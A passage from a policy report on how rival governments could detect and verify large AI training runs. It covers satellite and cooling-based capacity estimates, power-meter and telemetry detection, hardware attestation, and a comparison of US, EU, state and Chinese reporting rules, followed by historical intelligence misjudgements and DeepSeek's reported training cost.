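| Public statements | Whatever the company chooses to disclose | From years before a site opens to long afterwards | From exact to false |

### Construction

Satellite images show when a developer clears land, puts on roofs and finishes a building. GlobeSt's *A New Map Tracks the Race to Build Massive AI Data Centers* (2026) reports that the sites Epoch AI tracks take from just over a year to about 3.6 years to go from construction to operation. Construction therefore gives rivals their earliest warning, but it shows only that somebody will be able to carry out large runs.

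Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, is a good example of what outsiders can learn about a Chinese site. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) dates the land clearing to October 2023 and says the first building began operating in June 2025. Analysts inferred the June date from the finished structure and the coloured streaks that turning fans leave in satellite images. In March 2026 another building had cooling towers, but a crane still stood over it and no water vapour rose from the towers. By 12 May its fans were turning and cars were parked outside. By August the whole site had a capacity of 170 MW.

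The images leave a gap of almost ten weeks in which that building could have started operating, long enough for a month-long training run to begin and end. Governments can take pictures more often than a research institute can afford to, but a finished building looks much the same just before and just after a run starts.

Rivals can also use satellite images to check what companies claim. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* compares pictures of a data centre in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates, with statements by its builder, Khazna. On 21 April 2025 Khazna announced that the steel structures were complete, but an image taken 18 days earlier shows unfinished foundations. Khazna had first promised to open the site by the third quarter of 2025, and later gave December 2026 as the date for the first phase. A rival that relied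 on the original date would have expected the new capacity more than a year too early.

### Cooling equipment and power supply

Chips turn almost all the electricity they use into heat, so a large site needs large cooling equipment, most of it outdoors. Epoch AI's *Methodology* for its data-centre database explains how analysts count the cooling units, measure their fans, and estimate the capacity of each unit from the specifications of hundreds of products. Then they calculate:

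power for computing = capacity of each cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

The overhead allows for heat from other sources, such as lighting and power supplies. At a Google building in Omaha, Nebraska, analysts saw seven cooling towers with two 5.5-metre fans each and estimated a cooling capacity of 210.5 MW. A permit for the building implies almost exactly the same capacity.

Most estimates are less exact. Where Epoch AI could check its cooling model against other evidence, the model's results were between 77% and 118% of the reference value. But Epoch AI had adjusted the model to fit that evidence, so errors at new sites may be larger. It expects 80% of its power estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true figure, so a site it estimates at 100 MW probably has between 71 and 140 MW. In theory, the cooling model could be wrong by a factor of two.

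A mistake about the type of equipment can be worse. Epoch AI at first mistook the air-cooled condensers at Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin for cooling towers and calculated 1.5 gigawatts, far too much for a building of that size. Amazon's standard buildings have no obvious fans outside, though a single building can hold tens of thousands of chips.

Substations, gas turbines and backup generators offer a second way to estimate capacity. Epoch AI's six estimates for each building at OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas, drew on different kinds of evidence and ranged from 139 to 190 MW. The range for xAI's first Colossus site in Memphis was much wider, about 200 to 500 MW, and the published capacity was 300 MW. Aerial photographs of the same site showed 35 gas turbines by April 2025, when xAI had permission for 15.

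Permits can reveal a developer's plans before there is anything to photograph. American local governments often post them online, along with applications that state the number of buildings and the size of the generators. Rules differ in other countries, so a Chinese analyst may find better documents about American sites than an American analyst can find about Chinese ones. Most of the sites in Epoch AI's database are in the United States. In December 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the database covered 46% of the world's AI computing capacity, with a 90% range from 30% to 79%.

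Estimates also go out of date quickly. Epoch AI calculates that the computing capacity of the largest single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, so a year-old figure would be less than a third of the current one.

### Chips, staff and public statements

Chip sales reveal a company's total computing capacity. Nvidia disclosed that its four or five largest customers provided about half of its data-centre revenue. Epoch AI's *Methodology* (2026) for chip ownership divides this revenue among the customers using analysts' estimates and company spending. Epoch AI assumes chips go into use about three months after their sale. Sales figures can therefore give a short warning that a company's capacity will grow, but they don't show where the chips will go or what they will be used for.

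Hiring is the least studied of these signs. No known study has tested whether job advertisements predict a large run, and there is reason to doubt that they do, because a developer can use the same staff for successive models. The size of the team matters more, because a larger team has more people who could leak information. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) counts 287 named contributors to GPT-4, 529 to Meta's Llama 3 and 1,254 to Google's Gemini, though the companies define contributors differently. If each person independently had a 0.2% chance of telling a foreign government about the project, the chance of at least one leak would be 44% for a team of 287 and 92% for a team of 1,254. The real chance is unknown, and it may fall as AI takes over more of the work.

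Companies' public statements can be precise, but they tend to describe total capacity. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation*, OpenAI revealed in 2025 that it had used 0.2 gigawatts of computing capacity at the end of 2023 and 0.6 a year later, and estimated 1.9 for the end of 2025. A rival could learn from this that OpenAI's capacity was roughly tripling each year, but not when any training run began. Companies sometimes disclose particular runs, as SpaceX did when it said Grok 5 was in training at Colossus 2, but they are free to stop doing so.

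### From a building to a training run

The power of a data centre can be converted into an amount of compute. Suppose an observer knows that a site has 100 MW for computing and that each chip needs 1.4 kW, including its share of the servers and network. The site can then support about 71,000 chips (100,000 kW ÷ 1.4 kW). If each has a peak speed of 10^15 FLOP per second and the developer achieves 40% of it, 30 days of training would deliver:

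71,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 2.6 million seconds = about 7 × 10^25 FLOP

Small changes to the assumptions have large effects on the result.

| Change to the example | Compute of the run |
|---|---|
| None | 7 × 10^25 FLOP |
| True power is 71 MW | 5 × 10^25 FLOP |
| True power is 140 MW | 1.0 × 10^26 FLOP |
| Chips are as efficient as those at Horinger | 5 × 10^25 FLOP |
| Chips are as efficient as those at Colossus 2 | 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP |
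| Chips calculate with 8-bit numbers, at twice the speed | 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP |
| The run lasts 90 days | 2.2 × 10^26 FLOP |
| The run uses half the chips | 4 × 10^25 FLOP |
| The site only answers users' questions | 0 |

The two rows on efficiency follow from Epoch AI's estimates for those sites. Horinger needs about 2.1 kW to do the computing of one H100, and Colossus 2 needs about 0.85 kW. Epoch AI believes most of the largest runs use 8-bit numbers, which are less precise but faster to compute with.

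The last row matters most because it shows that an observer who knows only the power cannot tell a run of 7 × 10^25 FLOP from no training at all. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) warns that its figures are for capacity, which a site may not fully use, and that several users or projects may share a site. Its entry for the Omaha site, Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* (2026), estimates 237 MW but marks the user, Google DeepMind, as speculative. Ownership can also mislead an observer. For example, SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) owns Colossus 1, but Epoch AI lists Anthropic, a competitor of SpaceXAI, as the user.

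A thermal satellite launched in March 2026 can take images that show details 3.5 metres across, and the Federation of American Scientists suggests using such images to look for waste heat. The images might show that a site is running a heavy workload, but heat alone would not show that the workload is a training run, because inference also produces heat.

A power estimate is more useful for setting an upper limit on the size of a run. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that Horinger has only 7% of the computing capacity of Colossus 2. At 40% use, Horinger would need about six months to match the 5 × 10^26 FLOP of Grok 4, so an American analyst could safely rule out that a run of that size had been completed there in a month. The analyst could not rule this out for China as a whole, because a developer may use sites that outsiders haven't found, and a determined state could conceal or divide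 a run.

A rival could check only part of a notice from outside. It could confirm that the named site exists and is large enough for the declared run. It would usually have to take the run's starting date, true size and purpose on trust, unless it had a spy, an intercepted message or help from the sender.

### What cooperation could add

Baker and colleagues treat satellite images as a supplement to six stronger methods of verification: security features inside chips, devices that intercept data between chips, physical sensors such as power meters, protection for whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. Whistleblower programmes and interviews could start soon because they need no new technology, but it is unclear how well they would work against a state that chose its staff carefully. The technical methods still need years of research and testing.

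#### Chip inventories

The simplest technical check is to count chips. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) proposes that inspectors visit declared data centres, record the chips and install cameras to make sure no chips leave. Governments could begin this at once if they allowed the visits. Scher and Thiergart prefer tracking chips to searching for secret buildings, since few companies make advanced chips and a hidden site may be hard to find. An inventory would replace the example's estimate of 71,000 chips with an exact number, but it would not show how the chips were used.

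#### Power meters

A power meter at the site could help show whether the chips are training. At the timescale grid planners use, training resembles a steady industrial load near full power for days or months, while inference varies with users' requests, according to *AI Data Centers Meet Electrical Grids* (2026). Finer measurements give a clearer signal because, during training, power use rises while the chips calculate and falls while they exchange results, about once a second.

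*Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) describes a program that searches for this rhythm in the power supply of a whole site. One slow or overheated chip delays all the others, which makes the rhythm drift, so the program tracks it with a method from sonar and gravitational-wave research. In tests on five-minute recordings, it detected at least 96% of openly conducted training runs, with false alarms in 1% of recordings without a large run. It needs only two power readings a second.

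A day contains 288 five-minute recordings, so a false-alarm rate of 1% would mean about three false alarms a day at a site with no large training run. Kimpson and colleagues therefore also combined the recordings over time. In 2,000 simulated days without a large training run, the combined method raised three false alarms.

All these results come from simulated data. Kimpson and colleagues based the simulated training on published measurements but had not checked the simulated inference against real power records. The meter also responds to any work with a similar rhythm, including some kinds of inference. If an agreement allowed small training runs, the meter would detect those too, and total energy use gives only a weak limit on the amount of calculation. A meter could eventually help confirm the starting date in a notice, but it would not reliably confirm the size of the run.

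Experiments on real chips have been smaller. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, measured the power draw of a single Nvidia H200 ten million times a second. They could separate training, inference and other computing with 97% accuracy from 930 five-second recordings. Doing this from outside a building with thousands of chips will be harder.

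#### Logs

Chips also keep records of their own activity, such as how busy they are and how much memory they use. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Kimpson and colleagues, 2026) used more than 1,400 such records to teach a program to recognise training, and reports 98.2% accuracy when nobody disguises the work. However, the records come from equipment the owner controls.

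More detailed logs could show how much computing a site did for each purpose. The procedure that Scher and Thiergart describe has three steps:

1. The operator records what each chip did and for how long.
2. Inspectors repeat a sample of the recorded work in a data centre that both sides trust, and check that the results match.
3. They add up the chip-hours that the confirmed records do not cover, and work out whether enough remain for a forbidden run.

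In the example, 71,000 chips provide about 51 million chip-hours in 30 days. If the records account for 90% of them, the remaining 5 million could deliver only about 7 × 10^24 FLOP, which is below a compute threshold of 10^25. The records would reduce the largest possible undeclared run at that site to a tenth of what the power estimate allowed. But no data centre of the kind needed for the second step exists between rivals, and the records would expose some of the secrets that make governments reluctant to accept inspection.

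#### Hardware attestation

In hardware attestation, a chip, or a small processor next to it, signs a digital statement about the chip's location or work. An outsider can check the signature without trusting the chip's owner. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes sealing each AI chip and a supervising processor in an enclosure that erases its secret keys if anyone opens it. Many such devices could jointly confirm that a model took less than a given number of FLOP to train, without revealing the exact number or the training method.

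A device attached to AI chips could prove the size of a training run while protecting the developer's secrets, which would be close to ideal for a notice scheme. It would prove nothing about chips without the device, and no working system exists. Scher and Thiergart thought in November 2024 that engineers could design and test one version in less than two years and add it to existing chips, but *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes the wider project as still at an early design stage. The device's enclosure would have to withstand attacks by a state that owns the building and has unlimited time, and every party would have to trust the factories that make the devices.

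### Why compute is a weaker sign of capability

Even if a rival could measure a run's compute perfectly, it would learn less about the finished model than it would have a few years ago. This is partly because reinforcement learning can greatly improve a model with little compute, even long after the main run.

Inference can add capability without further training. Suppose a model solves a certain problem in 5% of its attempts, and a program can recognise a correct answer. With 50 independent attempts, which use 50 times as much compute as one, the chance of at least one success is 92% (1 − 0.95^50). Real attempts are less independent, and many tasks have no automatic check, but a state with many chips can still get much more capability from the same model than a state with few. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* warns that the line between training and inference may stop being a reliable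 basis for rules, and that their physical signatures may become harder to tell apart.

Better algorithms reduce the compute needed to reach a given level of ability. If they halved it every year, a model that took 10^26 FLOP to train at first would take 1.25 × 10^25 three years later. A notice rule with a fixed threshold of 10^26 would then miss models as capable as those it was meant to cover. Lowering the threshold each year would cover them, but also many more ordinary runs. Scher and Thiergart count progress in algorithms among the main difficulties for verification.

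Compute still matters, because reinforcement learning, inference and the experiments behind better algorithms all need chips. A country's total computing capacity may therefore be a better guide to its strength in AI than the size of any single run. Outsiders can estimate capacity much better than they can observe runs, and they can see it growing a year or more ahead. A government that fears a rival's new data centre will want an explanation during construction, long before any notice of a particular run.

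## Laws that make developers report large training runs

A government can give notice only of training runs it knows about, and private companies carry out most of the large ones. Before the US government could tell China about an American run, the company would have to report it. Since 2023, several laws, orders and bills have dealt with such reports. They differ mainly in what triggers the duty to report. In a few, the trigger is the plan for a training run, but in most it is the release of the finished model.

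### American reports on planned runs

President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of 30 October 2023 (Federal Register, 2023) came closest to a domestic requirement for advance notice. It required the Commerce Department to collect reports from companies developing, or showing an intent to develop, a "dual-use foundation model", meaning a large general-purpose model that could seriously endanger security, for instance by helping non-experts make biological weapons. Companies had to describe their "ongoing or planned activities" in training, say who held the model's parameters and how those parameters were protected, and supply the results of safety tests. Until Commerce set other thresholds, the requirement applied to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, or more than 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences.

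Anyone who owned a very large computing cluster also had to report its location and total computing power. The reporting threshold was a peak speed of 10^20 operations per second, or about 100,000 H100s. A cluster of that size could reach 10^26 FLOP in a month. The report could reach the government before anyone had planned a specific training run.

Another clause required the Commerce Department to propose rules under which American cloud companies would report any foreign customer who used their chips to train a large model with possible uses in cyberattacks. The US government would have learned of a rival's run without the rival's consent, which is closer to intelligence gathering than to notice from the rival. It would still have missed every run on the rival's own chips.

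Commerce collected its first reports through a mandatory survey in January 2024. That September it proposed a permanent procedure, which the Federal Register's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024) sets out:

1. Four times a year, on the 15th of January, April, July and October, a company tells Commerce by email about any run above 10^26 operations that it is carrying out or plans for the next six months. It does the same for large clusters.
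2. Commerce sends questions about training, security and safety tests, and the company has 30 days to answer.
3. If the answers are incomplete, the company has 14 days to correct them. It has seven days to answer any follow-up questions.
4. A company that has reported once and then has nothing new to report must say so every quarter, for seven quarters.

Under this schedule, Commerce would first hear of a run planned well ahead three to six months before it began, because the reporting dates are three months apart and each report looks six months ahead. But a run that a company decided on suddenly could finish before it was reported. A company with 100,000 chips that decided on 16 April to start training on 1 May could complete a run of 10^26 FLOP by the end of May and not report it until 15 July. A separate duty to report any newly planned run before it starts would close this gap.

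The fourth step makes silence easier to interpret. If a company has to confirm every quarter that it plans no large run, it can hide one only by lying in writing or missing a deadline, and officials can spot a missed deadline without satellite imagery. Two governments could exchange the same kind of quarterly statement.

The procedure would have taken companies little time. Commerce estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds and that all the reports together would take 5,000 hours a year. With 15 companies, that is about 83 hours each per quarter, or two weeks' work for one person.

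The legal basis was less suited to reassuring a rival. Commerce relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president demand information about industries important to national defence. It argued that manufacturers of arms such as aircraft, tanks and missile launchers would need to build AI models into their products. A Chinese official could conclude that the US government saw every large commercial run as a resource for the arms industry.

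President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, the day he returned to office. In the White House's *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025), he also told his advisers to review everything agencies had done under the revoked orders. The Commerce proposal seems to have lapsed. AGORA's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), an entry in a database of AI laws, listed it as unfinished in November 2024, and no final version or formal withdrawal has been found since.

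### The European Union's two-week rule

The EU's AI Act can also require notice before a training run ends, and unlike the American order it is still in force. The European Commission's *Article 52*, which gives the text as of July 2026, requires developers to notify the Commission, the EU's executive, of any general-purpose model with "high-impact capabilities". They must do so within two weeks after the model meets this condition or "it becomes known that it will be met". The Act presumes that a model has such capabilities if its total training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP, according to the Commission's *General FAQ*.

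Whether this amounts to advance notice depends on when a developer "knows". The Act's explanatory text, reproduced in the law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 112*, notes that training takes considerable planning and that developers allocate compute in advance. Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025) reports that the Commission's 2025 guidelines explicitly allow for notice to fall due before training is complete. The guidelines do not bind the courts, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them.

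Suppose a developer assigns 100,000 chips on 1 December to a twelve-week run that will start on 1 March. On a strict reading, it knows on 1 December that the model will pass 10^25 FLOP, and it has to notify the Commission by 15 December. But Article 52 does not say how certain a developer has to be, so the developer could argue that plans often change and that it knew for certain only when the run passed the threshold, on its third day. The notice would then be due on 17 March, more than two weeks into training.

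The notice must contain the information needed to show that the model meets the condition. Article 52 doesn't require the developer to give the site, starting date or purpose of the run, the details a worried foreign government would most want to know. A developer may argue in its notice that the model is an exception and poses no "systemic risk", the Act's term for the large-scale harm that the most capable models could cause. The Commission can reject the argument.

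If the Commission finds a model that nobody has reported, it can classify the model on its own initiative. In practice this is mainly a check on released models, because detecting a training run in progress would be as hard for the Commission as for a foreign intelligence service.

These duties have applied since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since August 2026. Developers of models already on the market in August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply, according to the European Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*. The Commission must publish a list of models with systemic risk. Article 52 does not require the list to include the date of each notice, so outsiders may not be able to tell from it whether a developer gave notice before, during or after training.

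### State laws in California, New York and Illinois

American states have mostly not regulated training runs. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, which compares American and foreign rules up to June 2026, finds four recurring duties, none of which is to give notice of a planned run. Developers of very large models must write a safety framework, publish it, assess their models' risks and reduce those risks.

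Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's law, S.B. 53, in September 2025. It requires developers to publish a report on a new model by the time they release it. New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed that December, takes effect on 1 January 2027. Illinois approved a law, S.B. 315, by June 2026. Developers must also report serious incidents, within 72 hours in New York and, in California, by a deadline that depends on the incident's severity. Illinois goes further by requiring outside evaluators.

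An earlier Californian bill, S.B. 1047, would have required developers, before training a model, to have a safety protocol and a way to shut the model down. It would also have imposed duties on companies that rent out computing power. Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. CSIS concludes that the strictest state bills have failed, while those that resemble what companies already do have become law.

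Even the milder laws may not last. President Trump ordered the Commerce Department to identify state laws that may force developers to "disclose or report information" in violation of the First Amendment or other parts of the Constitution (Federal Register, 2025). According to CSIS, the order also created a task force to challenge state laws in court, and in March 2026 the White House asked Congress to override them. A law requiring companies to announce their training runs could face the same constitutional objection.

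### Access to finished models before release

The Trump administration became more worried about advanced AI in April 2026, when Anthropic restricted the release of its model Mythos, which could reportedly find thousands of software vulnerabilities by itself. Officials considered a review before release, but developers' participation under the resulting Executive Order 14409, signed in June, is voluntary. The order encourages them to let the government and some critical infrastructure operators use a new model in the 30 days before its release. Earlier drafts had set the period at 90 days, according to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026).

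The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* says the order expands voluntary oversight without requiring licensing or advance approval. Google DeepMind, Microsoft, xAI, Anthropic and OpenAI have separate agreements that let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal testing centre, evaluate models before release.

Access to a finished model reveals much more than a notice of its training, because testers can measure what the model does instead of guessing from a FLOP figure. But this access comes only after the run, and no government would want to give it to a rival.

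Senator Mark Warner's Secure AI Act, proposed in July 2026, would require a developer, at least 21 days before releasing a model, to give the National Security Agency the model's parameters and the software needed to run it, according to King & Spalding's *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access* (2026). The agency could advise changes but could not block the release. A developer that refused access could face a fine of at least $100,000 a day. The bill covers any model that performs well, or could be modified to perform well, at tasks that seriously endanger security or public safety. It has no fixed compute threshold, so better algorithms would not make it outdated. But nobody can be sure whether a model is covered until somebody has trained and tested it, so this definition would not work for advance notice of training.

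### Two bills that reach further back

Warner's Data Center Tax Accountability and Disclosure Act would apply long before a model's release. The owner of a new data centre that needs 25 MW or more would have to send federal agencies estimates of its electricity, water and backup power at least 180 days before the site opened. Owners of existing sites would report every year, and the agencies would publish the information annually on their websites. Warner wants to inform Americans about the use of power and water, but foreign analysts could read the figures too.

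The size limit is low enough to cover almost any site that matters for large runs. At 1.4 kW per chip, a 25 MW site could power about 18,000 chips. Running at 40% of peak speed, they would need 16 days to reach 10^25 FLOP and more than five months to reach 10^26. The reports would be more exact than estimates from satellite images, but they would not show which runs a site hosted. King & Spalding thought both of Warner's bills were unlikely to pass in their current form before the session ended.

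The bipartisan *FRONTIER Act* (2026), proposed in the U.S. House of Representatives, would also apply from near the start of training. Representative Jay Obernolte's text of 22 July counts a company as a frontier developer once it has trained, or has "initiated the training of", a model above 10^26 FLOP. The total includes any later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, so a model with 9 × 10^25 FLOP of pre-training would cross the threshold if its developer later added 2 × 10^25 FLOP of reinforcement learning. A developer therefore could not avoid the law by splitting a model's training into stages.

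A large frontier developer, with revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years, would have to register with Commerce before developing such a model. It would face a penalty of $10,000 for each day it was unregistered. The registration would identify only the company, its offices, its main owners and three contacts, and would include nothing about any training run. A company that newly qualified as large would also have 90 days to register, enough time to complete a run of 10^26 FLOP on 100,000 chips.

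The bill's other duties begin later. A developer would have to publish a report on each new model by the time of release, and report serious incidents to Commerce within 72 hours. Every three months, large frontier developers would also have to send Commerce a summary of the catastrophic risks from using their models inside the company. Officials might learn about a powerful model from these summaries before the public did, though the training would already be over.

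### China's filing rules

China regulates services rather than training runs. Its Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services, which took effect in August 2023, apply to companies that offer tools such as chatbots to the public in China. If a service could influence public opinion or mobilise people, the company must carry out a security assessment and file details with the authorities, in practice before launch.

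The Measures have no compute threshold, and they exempt developers that don't offer their models to the Chinese public. A developer must therefore file for a small model behind a popular chatbot but not for a record-breaking run for internal research. Like the American laws on release, the Measures would give officials little information about runs in progress, though the Chinese government may learn of those runs in other ways.

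### How the rules compare

| Rule | Who reports | What triggers the report | When | Who receives it | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110, US | Developers and owners of large clusters | Ongoing or planned training, usually above 10^26 FLOP | Before, during and after training | Commerce Department | Revoked in January 2025 |
| Commerce proposal, US | The same | A run above 10^26 FLOP, under way or planned within six months | Every quarter | Commerce Department | No final rule known |
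| AI Act, Article 52, EU | Developers of general-purpose models | 10^25 FLOP, reached or expected | Within two weeks, possibly before training | European Commission | In force |
| Laws of California, New York and Illinois | Developers of very large models | Mainly release and serious incidents | By release or after an incident | The public and state authorities | California in force, New York from January 2027, Illinois approved |
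| Executive Order 14409, US | Developers that volunteer | Planned release | Up to 30 days before release | Federal government and some infrastructure operators | In force, voluntary |
| Secure AI Act, US | Developers of models with dangerous capabilities | Planned release | At least 21 days before release | National Security Agency | Bill of July 2026 |
| Data Center Act, US | Owners of sites of 25 MW or more | Opening and operating a site | 180 days before opening, then yearly | Federal agencies and the public | Bill of July 2026 |
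| FRONTIER Act, US | Developers above 10^26 FLOP | Release, incidents and internal use | By release, within 72 hours or every three months | The public and the Commerce Department | Bill of July 2026 |
| Interim Measures, China | Companies offering services to the public | Launch of a service | In practice before launch | Chinese authorities | In force |

Most of these duties are tied to a model's release. The data-centre bill and registration under the FRONTIER Act would apply earlier, but neither would reveal a particular run. Only the 2023 order, the Commerce proposal and Article 52 deal with runs that are planned or under way, and of these only Article 52 applies now. It affects timing greatly, at least on the strict reading. The next table uses the run that starts on 1 March and assumes that training ends on 24 May and the developer releases the model on 1 September.

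| Rule | First report about this model due by | Compared with the start of training |
|---|---|---|
| Article 52, strict reading | 15 December | 76 days before |
| Commerce proposal | 15 January | 45 days before |
| Article 52, lenient reading | 17 March | 16 days after |
| Executive Order 14409 (voluntary) | 2 August | 154 days after |
| Secure AI Act | 11 August | 163 days after |
| California's law, and the FRONTIER Act's public report | 1 September | 184 days after |

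It makes sense for lawmakers to focus on release, because their main concern is harm to the public and most people encounter a model only once it is out. A rival government may be most afraid before then, while the model is still secret. It may also worry about models that nobody intends to release, which most of the rules would not cover. The EU's AI Act, for example, does not apply to AI that serves only military or national security purposes.

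### Whether a rival could learn anything

None of these rules requires anyone to notify a rival state. Sharing reports made under the Commerce proposal would have been difficult, because the Defense Production Act forbids officials to disclose what companies report. The act has one exception, which applies when the president decides that keeping the information secret would harm national defence. A president who believed that telling Beijing about a run would prevent a dangerous misunderstanding could try to use it, though companies would probably object. No federal rule now in force is known to make American developers report planned runs, so Washington could promise China complete notices only if Congress passed a new law or every large developer volunteered the information.

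Anyone, including foreign intelligence services, can read the public documents. Safety frameworks and reports on new models describe how a company handles risk and what a finished model can do. They may gradually make a developer look more predictable, but they would not help a rival interpret a run in progress.

The EU's AI Act comes closest to providing international notice, though only as a side effect. It applies to foreign companies that put their models on the EU market, so American and Chinese developers may both have to report large models to the same office in Brussels. The EU is not a party to the rivalry between Washington and Beijing in the way those governments are, and companies seem able to accept reporting to it. But Article 52 does not require the Commission to pass notices on, and it protects developers' trade secrets. The notices also come from companies, so neither government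 has vouched for them.

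## How AI developers differ from states

Under the agreements on exercises and missile tests, governments announce what their own forces will do. A private company planning a training run differs from an army in several ways that affect advance notice.

| | Army preparing an exercise | Company preparing a training run |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides | The government and its generals | The company's managers |
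| Who knows beforehand | The defence ministry | The company, and its government only if somebody tells it |
| Reason for publicity | To deter or reassure a rival | To attract investors, customers and staff |
| Reason for secrecy | To hide plans from an enemy | To hide plans from competitors, often in the same country |
| Whom a rival holds responsible | The state | The company or the state, depending on relations between the two countries |

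### Who decides and who knows

A general needs troops, fuel and money from his government to hold a large exercise, so the defence ministry knows the dates early. A company can start a large training run with only its managers' approval and chips that it already owns or rents. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, contrasts AI with nuclear weapons, space exploration and telecommunications, in which states were much more involved. Shoker, Reddie and colleagues (2024), in *New Tools Are Needed to Address the Risks Posed by AI-Military Integration*, note that many successful Cold War confidence-building measures involved only governments, and want AI laboratories to help design new ones.

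In August 2026 OpenAI delayed the release of Astra, a model it thought might be able to carry out serious cyberattacks by itself. A White House official said the company had "voluntarily informed the administration", according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).

Without a reporting law, a government that promised to announce every large run would depend on every developer in the country to tell it in time. If there are ten such runs a year and each has a 95% chance of being reported, the government has about a 60% chance (0.95^10) of hearing about all ten. If a rival discovers a run that nobody announced, it can't tell whether the government hid the run or didn't know about it.

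A dishonest government could let a company carry out the decisive training run and then claim it didn't know. It could not plausibly make the same claim about its army, because no defence ministry would admit that several divisions had left their barracks without its knowledge.

It is usually normal for a company to keep a training run to itself, whereas a general who hid a large exercise from his own government would be close to mutiny. Armies do sometimes mislay information, as Russia's did with Norway's letter about its rocket.

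### What a company gains from talking and from silence

Developers spend hundreds of millions of dollars on a large run before the model earns anything. They raise much of this money by persuading investors that they will be among the leaders, so they have a reason to announce big sites early and to describe their progress favorably. Engineers and customers are also more likely to choose a company that seems to be ahead.

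Competitors can use the start date of a training run to estimate when the new model will arrive, and its size and method to infer what the developer thinks will work. AI companies therefore say little about particular runs. A foreign government that listens to them hears about their enormous ambitions but not the commercial purpose of a run, and knowing that purpose might have calmed it.

OpenAI wants a rule requiring developers to publicly track their progress toward AI that improves itself, but it also wants to protect "security and proprietary information". That would include the size, site and method of a training run.

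A company that misleads investors in a stock-market filing risks lawsuits and fines, so SpaceX's statement in a filing that Grok 5 was in training is more trustworthy than the same statement in an interview would be. No comparable penalty applies when a company misleads a foreign government.

A company also has a weaker reason than a state to prevent a war. Suppose that announcing a run costs a company $50 million, because a competitor uses the information, and lowers the risk of a $10 trillion war by one in 100,000. The announcement is worth $100 million to the world, but a company that would bear a thousandth of the damage gains only $100,000, so it would not announce the run. These numbers are invented, but the gap between the company's benefit and the world's would be large under almost any assumptions. A legal duty that covered all developers would also lower the cost of announcing,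 because each would learn as much about its competitors as they learned about it.

### States have misjudged technology without any help from companies

Correcting an overestimate of a rival may not stop a race that has already begun. During the Second World War, American officials greatly overestimated the German bomb project. In May 1942 James Conant, who helped direct American atomic research, thought the Germans might be as much as a year ahead. But the German army had decided a few months earlier that a bomb was too far off to affect the war, and German physicists worked on a small scale, mostly toward a reactor. American investigators learned this in November 1944 from papers they found in Strasbourg. The American project, which by then employed more than 100,000 people, continued. Joseph Rotblat was almost the only one of its scientists to leave once the German threat had gone.

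In early 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that leading American physicists no longer published anything on nuclear fission. He correctly inferred that they were working on a bomb and wrote to Stalin. His reasoning was sound because physicists had published freely on fission until shortly before. AI companies have stopped publishing the details of their training for commercial reasons, so a similar silence today is much weaker evidence of a secret state project.

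The "missile gap" was another large overestimate. In August 1958 American intelligence agencies thought that the Soviet Union could have 500 intercontinental missiles by 1961 or 1962. In September 1961, using satellite photographs, they estimated that it had between 10 and 25 launchers. Khrushchev's boasts contributed to the error, but some Americans also stood to gain from high estimates. The US Air Force, which made the highest ones, wanted money for its own missiles and bombers, and John F. Kennedy campaigned on the supposed gap in 1960. If a company exaggerates its plans to impress investors, foreign generals and AI companies that want more money from their own governments could be just as willing to believe it.

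States ran all the projects in these cases, so putting governments in charge of AI would not by itself prevent such errors.

### DeepSeek's $5.6 million

On 20 January 2025 DeepSeek, a Chinese company, released R1, a model competitive with the best American reasoning models of the time. Commentators focused on a training cost of about $5.6 million, far below what American companies were spending. The American investor Marc Andreessen called R1 "AI's Sputnik moment". On 27 January Nvidia lost nearly $600 billion of its market value.

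The number came from DeepSeek's technical report on V3, the model it had used to make R1. DeepSeek had multiplied 2.788 million chip-hours by an assumed rental price of $2 an hour, which gives $5.576 million. It warned in the report that this left out earlier research and experiments. Many readers still compared the cost of one final run with the entire budgets of American laboratories.

Within days, the research firm SemiAnalysis estimated that DeepSeek had spent well over $500 million on hardware. In September 2025, DeepSeek reported that the extra training that turned V3 into R1 had cost only $294,000, so the final runs had indeed been cheap. In *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), the American agencies NSA, CISA and FBI called the $5.6 million figure misleading. They argued that it left out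 the true cost of data that DeepSeek had obtained through distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another.

This last correction comes from a rival government, and its details warrant caution. The agencies list GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the American models that DeepSeek supposedly used for V3 and R1. Both came out in the second half of 2025, months after the release that caused the shock. The agencies may have meant later versions of DeepSeek's models, but those two American models can't explain how DeepSeek trained the originals.

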